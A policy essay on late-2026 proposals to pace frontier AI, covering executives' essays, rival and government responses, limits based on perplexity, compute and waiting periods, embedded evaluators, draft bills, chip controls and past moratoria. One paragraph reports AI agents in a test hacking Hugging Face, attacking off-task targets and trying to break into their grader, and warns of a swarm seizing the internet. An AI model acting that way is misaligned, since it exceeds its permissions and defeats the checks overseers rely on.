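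| Pacing | Amodei in September 2026 | No set date | Progress is slower than it would otherwise have been |

Pacing is the hardest to judge. Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast" under his plan, so an outsider would have to compare actual progress with faster progress that never happened. The employees' request was the easiest to sign because it required nothing immediate from their employers. That may help explain why Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed it, as did Amodei.

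A signature can be useful even when the signer risks little by giving it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In the game where trust matters, each company has to know that its rivals see the danger, and that they know it does too. But Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned beneath the same statement that pacing would work only if it were international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

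### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment (how far an AI system pursues what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

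Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test that same summer. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

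He can also now answer his question about time. Today's models are capable enough for researchers to study how a powerful system can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

The 2023 letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts spend the pause writing shared safety rules, with outside audits, while governments built up the capacity to regulate AI. Much of that work did not require experiments on powerful models. In July 2026 Amodei and his fellow signatories complained that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI, and three more years of work might have produced some of them. Amodei's argument is stronger for technical research, since nobody could have studied the Hugging Face failure in a model that was incapable of it.

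Waiting for better models to study made a slowdown more useful but also much more expensive. By late September, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to that month's events by asking every country to license AI developers, hold them liable for harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Amodei wants companies to pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

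The larger disagreement now is over how much time is enough. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026): restraining AI, making new systems safe, and judging how risky they are. Extra time reduces the danger only if people use it to improve at least one of the last two.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think researchers need many years before they can be highly confident of controlling a superintelligent system. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to show China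 that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei rejects this in his follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Nobody can settle this dispute by experiment beforehand. Amodei's extra year or two would leave most of the alignment work undone if the problem is as hard as Lifland's group thinks, but if he is right, a pause of many years would mostly delay the benefits.

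Those benefits could be very large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people would die in each year of delay whom AI could have saved, and people who want a slowdown have to weigh those deaths against the lives they hope to save.

Some opponents also fear that a pause would never end. The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors, whose money would be hard to bring back. People might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a permanent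 stop is very unlikely. She compares people who fear one to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

Earlier pauses give each of them some support. The flu researchers' moratorium and the 2014 suspension of funding for virus research both lasted much longer than planned, but the work resumed. SCoPEx never resumed, although it was one troubled project with few likely paying customers. Work on a technology as profitable as AI seems more likely to restart too early than to never restart.

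### Should one company stop first?

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little. The company wrote that it "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the passage second-hand.

In autumn 2026, supporters of a global pause disagreed about campaigns for AI companies to stop unilaterally. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who concentrate on getting companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which he shortened to SURA. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who may be building something that could kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that the obvious first step is to stop and tell others to stop.

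Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a more limited version. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would stop its capability research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals did not follow, it would start training again. In the payoff table, the company would accept a payoff of 0 for a short period to find out whether the others were willing to slow.

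Geoffrey Irving's plan avoids the objection that a company pausing alone gives up the race for good, but the company would still have to judge whether rivals had followed. Irving himself points out, against Alexander, that companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which makes it hard to get them to promise to pause if others do. His plan would require a similar judgement when the company decided whether to resume, and by then its staff and investors would be impatient.

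Anthropic has tried something much smaller. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November. According to Lifland, the company put off one large training run by six weeks but did not stop its research. His group used a model to estimate that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The delay shows that a company can hold back a visible step on its own, but it is very little evidence of whether a company would accept a delay that required a large sacrifice.

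### Replies from rivals and governments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's September essay the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit outside evaluators too. Musk replied that Amodei was "right". *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to most of these companies, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

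Musk had also signed the 2023 letter while starting xAI, which is a reason not to read too much into this agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player can sincerely want mutual restraint and still race the others.

The US government was openly hostile to slowing down. In June, White House officials accused Anthropic of exaggerating the risks, and critics saw its warnings as a way to hold back rivals. In September, President Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". He preferred a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Basu describes it as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and mentions possible future laws, but it lets the companies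 continue development and regulate themselves. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

The government can restrain frontier AI companies when it chooses. Parekh recalls that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

China's foreign ministry was no more receptive. TechRadar reports that Beijing called the push for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and that spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay helps explain the reaction. In it, he warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and promised that pacing need not sacrifice America's lead. He also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips.

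China's government could see that as a request to agree to stay second. The payoff table gives both players 3 if both slow, but China may value a permanent second place at no more than the 1 it would get from a race. It would then have no reason to accept. Amodei's third step therefore depends on finding terms that China would prefer to racing, and his emphasis on the American lead makes those terms harder to find.

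Two weeks later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026, covers both sides' statements). Xi also said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). The channel could help to contain an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

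There was more support at the United Nations, where leaders met in the same week as the summit. Aguirre's institute summarised what happened. A UN-backed independent scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump, however, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

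Finland and Norway have no frontier AI company, so they were mostly asking others for restraint, much like the African governments that want a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports a demand from outside government that goes further than pacing. The US government thinks Amodei's position would slow the industry too much, while supporters of a moratorium think it would let the industry continue.

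### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, objects to the companies' role more than to the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, means what he writes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf expects the company to revise its commitments once they get in its way. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a model, but Karpf notes that banks have them because the government requires it.

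Karpf overstates his claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay called on governments to make other companies match Anthropic's first step, and his November essay proposed legislation. The September essay also acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel. Karpf's objection is stronger when applied to how the rules are drafted. A law written around one company's existing practices requires fewer changes from that company than from its rivals, even if nobody intended this.

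Other critics see a commercial motive in slowing down itself. Thompson (2026) accepts in *Frontier Overhangs* that the calls may be sincere, but thinks a slower pace would also benefit the leading companies by giving them time to catch up with the consequences of their own models' progress. This motive is a reason for suspicion, but it could also make an agreement more stable, since companies are more likely to keep a promise that serves their interests.

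A further difficulty with Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei concedes, is that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Leading gives the company more influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals both to adopt better safety practices and to develop AI faster. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

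Some people who want AI to advance quickly also support pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that careful movement gets you there sooner. The idea is plausible if moving too fast risks a disaster that would bring much harsher limits. Suppose racing would reach a goal in four years, but with a 50% chance of an accident that leads to a six-year ban. The average wait would be seven years, so a careful route that took six would be quicker.

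By the same calculation, accelerationists would stop supporting restraint if the chance of the accident were low enough. At 20%, racing would take 5.2 years on average, compared with six for the slower route. Someone who fears that the accident could kill millions would still choose the slower route.

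## Making an AI slowdown verifiable and binding

A company that wants to slow down can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same unless somebody measures their pace. A binding slowdown needs a quantity to measure, a limit on that quantity, an inspector, a penalty for breaking the limit and a rule for lifting it. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September provides for outside evaluators, who are inspectors of a kind, but it sets no limit for them to enforce.

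### What to measure

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well, such as writing code that works.

Perplexity is a score for the first stage. To calculate it, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

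loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. He also wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone, such as replacing the current practice of reading a model's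 written reasoning. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each threshold. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman also said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

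In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if developers have to meet a real condition before each rise, but OpenAI has not yet proposed a number, an inspector or a penalty. Perplexity also can't show how far a model exceeds people in general, because language models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago, when they were still much worse at most other things.

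Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool", but thought that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its loss limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, because loss doesn't measure those gains. That would be bad for safety, since rewarding a model for results can also teach it to cheat.

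A company can even alter its score by changing how it splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. Under a rule that forbids a loss below 0.70, only the second company is in violation. Measuring loss per character on a common, secret text would solve this problem, but it wouldn't stop a company from submitting one model for measurement and using another.

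#### Counting operations

The older proposal is to limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan's figures weaken the case for that approach. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the totals are not low because that stage was left out. Another user replied that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the company's largest could have used more.

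A fixed compute limit allows more capable models as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁶. To keep capabilities where they were, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year and know about methods that companies keep secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

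But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a reason to limit the compute a company spends on all its research rather than on any single model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the company's compute serves customers. The company could keep earning money during the slowdown, which makes the limit easier to accept.

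Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough if companies had a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. The harder problem may be deciding which work counts, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

#### Counting days

Amodei proposes requiring a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has started with 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Safety and security teams can use the model during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Amodei describes the arrangement as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

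Using their forecasting model, Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are middle values from very uncertain forecasts. For the longer wait, they also made the generous assumption that it would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

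| Quantity | What an inspector would check | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The model's predictions on a common text | Improve the model through reinforcement learning |
| Compute for one training run | Chips, speed and time | Use more efficient methods |
| Compute for capabilities research | Logs of every job | Describe capabilities work as something else |
| Waiting period | Dates, and who uses the new model | Call each improvement minor |

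### Inspectors inside the companies

Each of these checks requires access to a company's internal systems. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

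One figure that matters for pacing already comes from the evaluator METR, which published a finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company also wants outsiders to monitor how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anyone enforcing a limit on research compute would need the compute figures.

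Redactions are reasonable when a report would help someone steal a model, but a company could also use them to remove the number that shows it has broken a promise. One remedy is to give the full report to a regulator and publish the redacted version. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a similar idea in Amodei's proposals for legislation, which would have companies share sensitive information about risks and incidents with evaluators, regulators or both.

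METR also lacks the powers of the bank supervisors Amodei takes as a model. Their agency can order a bank to change what it does, but METR can only report. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued in a coalition letter to the Senate that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. Since then, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This makes it harder for a company to go without an inspector, but the auditors still need a rule to check companies against.

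### What the law could block

Amodei followed his three steps of September with five principles for an American law, which he set out in his essay of 30 November. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine each model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
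3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.
5. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Risk assessments and evaluators would provide information, while the power to block, the waiting period and the thresholds could slow a company down. The government's ability to act before release matters because a company can use an unreleased model to develop the next one.

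Lifland supports the power to block but doubts the thresholds. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough. He and his colleagues would rather limit research compute, because an inspector can count chip-hours without making those judgements. But this limit would slow safe capabilities research as well as dangerous research.

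Amodei's principles are also stricter than a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress a few weeks earlier, which *Politico* published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a lower bar, "an unacceptable risk to the public". He would also leave states free to pass stronger laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. The bill that Anthropic lobbies for in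 2027 will be better evidence of its position than either document.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power to block | Power to limit the pace |
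|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Yes, since every release of an advanced model would need approval | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, with emergency orders to halt | Yes |

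The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills that could directly impose a slowdown. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act's approval system would put financial pressure on companies, because a company that cannot release a model loses the income from it. That pressure would be weaker on a company that mainly wants the model for its own research.

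The SAFE AI Act's penalties would include fines and liability for unintended actions a model takes against other people. Fines have to be large to deter companies this valuable. If breaking a limit were worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors caught half of all violations, the company would profit on average from cheating if the fine were under $20 billion. A company would find it harder to treat an order to stop as a business expense.

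Timing is the draft's main weakness. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, so a bill that became law in June 2027 would not take full effect until December 2028. Amodei's warning in September about swarms of AI agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the early powers are for a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". They could stop a particular model in a crisis but are poorly suited to slowing an industry gradually.

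None of the three is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte that would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version would let states go beyond the national standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

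### Chips as a chokepoint

American law can bind American AI companies, but China has AI companies of its own, and hardware offers a way to reach them. Frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips they buy, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. By the usual tests, few inputs to any technology look like better chokepoints.

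The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and an end to China's remote use of foreign data centres. He also wants companies to guard their models against theft and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Mowshowitz supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

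Buyers have found ways round existing export controls. In early December Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told Congress that he had been unaware of any diversion of its chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Members of both parties were openly sceptical, Hashim and his colleagues report. Whatever Huang knew, export controls are weak if they depend on sellers knowing where their products end up, because sellers may not know.

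More efficient training causes a deeper problem, because inspectors would have to look for many more sites, and much smaller ones. An H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in training. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, in a data centre that uses tens of megawatts and is hard to hide. If better methods needed only a tenth of the operations, 3,200 chips drawing only a few megawatts would be enough.

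Open-weight models weaken the chokepoint further. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without the chips needed to train it. They still need some chips to run it, so chip controls can limit how many copies run at once, but the controls can't undo the release.

A slowdown in the United States would probably slow its competitors too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is a good answer to the claim that American restraint simply hands the lead to China, but only a partial one, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research, and nobody knows how much of their progress depends on American work.

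### A treaty or a slower race

Lifland's group sees an American pause as a step towards an international deal. One model it suggests for that deal is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². They would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing AI systems.

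The ban would apply at 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold, but more efficient training could close that gap within a few years. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ after a little over four years. If it rose tenfold a year, that would take two years. The margin is even smaller because, according to Kaplan, many frontier models started from below 10²⁶. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient training.

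That prohibition is the most necessary part of the draft and the hardest to enforce. A researcher can think of a better algorithm without using any chips that inspectors could count, so governments would have to watch people as well as machines. Many people who would accept limits on data centres would object to limits on what scientists may study. The draft's supporters can reply that useful ideas need testing on large numbers of chips, so controlling the chips would slow this research even when nobody detected it.

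If the United States or China violated an agreement to slow AI development, the main penalty would be that the other country resumed development, since nobody can fine either of them. That threat can sustain the agreement if each side values the other's restraint and would detect a violation in time to respond. It fails if one side could gain a decisive lead before the other noticed.

The present evidence supports Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible. The draft agreement acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist, and the responses from Washington and Beijing this autumn suggest the same. Amodei also considers a pause undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't specify what evidence would persuade it, and critics find the same gap in other companies' limits.

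Both sides agree that a country slowing down alone is limited by its lead, which it can use up only once. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Strict export controls might bring that lead close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but probably not to the many years that Lifland's group thinks necessary.

Pacing AI development and pausing it would both need chip tracking, accurate logs of how companies use their compute, and inspectors who can publish what they find. Governments could start putting these in place before choosing between the two. Even people who think the danger is small have a reason not to wait, because every gain in efficiency makes a future agreement harder to verify.

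## Judging whether restraint was restored and what it cost

Inspectors can find out whether an AI company kept within a limit. It is harder to tell whether the company would have slowed down anyway, or whether the delay was worthwhile. Five steps help with both questions, and they work best if whoever is judging writes down the first two before knowing the result.

1. Name the act that the limit is meant to stop.
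2. Set a baseline for how much of it people were doing, or were about to do.
3. Look for displacement, including work that continues under another name.
4. Check whether the limit has outlasted the government or leaders who adopted it.
5. Estimate what would have happened without it.

The campaign against ocean fertilisation is old enough to take through all five. Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Scientists ran about a dozen experiments between 1993 and 2005. In 2007 the American entrepreneur Russ George announced that his company, Planktos, would fertilise 10,000 square kilometres of ocean near the Galápagos Islands. Scientists and environmental groups protested, and Planktos dropped the plan. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) follows what happened next.

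A judge can call the campaign a success or a failure by choosing afterwards which act it was meant to stop. It did well at first in stopping large commercial releases, but it soon failed to stop all experiments. In 2009 German ministries halted Lohafex, a German-Indian research cruise, but independent reviews found in its favour and the scientists had their data within weeks.

Judging whether a limit worked depends as much on its purpose as on its target. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria and concluded that each purpose needs its own test. A moratorium for managing risk works if it gives people time to assess the danger and write rules that others trust. A moratorium for bargaining, such as the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica, works if it stops provocations while governments negotiate. But some opponents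 of whaling think killing whales is wrong whatever the risk to the species. In a conflict like that, a moratorium partly satisfies one side at the other's expense, so no single verdict is possible.

Herzog and Parson rate the recombinant DNA pause as highly effective by the risk-management test. They judge the flu researchers' voluntary pause more harshly, because outsiders found the controls that followed too permissive and became more worried.

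Judgments about whether restraint was restored depend heavily on the baseline, as nuclear weapons show. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, but some models had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. The number has nearly doubled under the treaty, yet it is at least eleven below those predictions. Forecasts are a shaky baseline because people often publish alarming ones to prompt action. Business plans can be similarly inflated. Planktos and its rivals announced far more ocean fertilisation than they had ever carried out.

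A trend is a better measure than a count for a technology that improves steadily. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the pattern to look for: steady growth, a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trendline. A pause that ends this way has delayed progress but has not changed the level the technology eventually reaches.

Geoengineering work can be displaced into projects with other names or stated aims. George reappeared in 2012 as a leader of the company that fertilised the ocean off Haida Gwaii, this time to restore salmon. Later ventures have preferred words such as "seeding" and "nourishment". Low and his co-authors call this camouflage, though they admit it is hard to distinguish from an honest description of a project with several aims. In 2011 an American team studied how particles affect clouds off California, and campaigners did not oppose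 it. Other scientists later pointed out that the work was also relevant to cloud brightening. Anyone judging whether restraint was restored should therefore look for what people physically do, not for the word "geoengineering".

The forum essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives a reason to expect less research to move abroad than critics of restraint predict. Countries that flout international norms seldom attract innovation, which needs capital, educated workers and the rule of law. Copying is much easier than innovating, so the argument is weaker once there is a working version to copy.

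**Survival.** In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on marine pollution, adopted an amendment to regulate ocean fertilisation. That gave the limit a better chance of outlasting the protesters, but a limit is only tested when someone in power wants to drop it. The United States dropped its 2024 policy on risky pathogens before it took effect. Governments can abandon treaties too. The treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences lasted thirty years, until the United States left it in 2002. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed eight arms control and environmental regimes and found that none had criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their rules on ending mostly cover a single state that wants to leave, so withdrawals are the main thing to monitor.

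The campaign stopped one voyage, but it probably deserves only part of the credit for the lack of an industry. In the Lohafex experiment, most of the carbon the plankton absorbed did not stay in the ocean for long, so companies would have struggled to sell credits for it even if nobody had objected. Climos, a rival of Planktos that had published a code of conduct, closed in 2011 and blamed governments for failing to support the market.

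### What the comparative studies found

Low and his co-authors screened 44 climate experiments and examined 21, which they chose mainly for visible controversy. They found that one alliance of environmental groups made much the same case against very different projects. The alliance warned of a slippery slope and local harm, objected to the lack of consent, cited the 2010 biodiversity decision as a moratorium, and pressured the host government over its reputation.

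Yet ten of the 21 were trials of enhanced weathering (spreading crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide), and hardly any of those drew prominent criticism. One of these projects ran on farmland in the United States, Australia and Malaysia. The SCoPEx flight that the Saami Council stopped would have released nothing, so physical scale evidently does not explain which experiments people oppose.

A newer, broader study, *Exploring global climate intervention experiments* (Sovacool, Baum and colleagues, 2025), drew on 118 interviews about 20 projects, including tree planting and seagrass restoration. Uncontroversial projects like these are a useful comparison when studying what provokes opposition.

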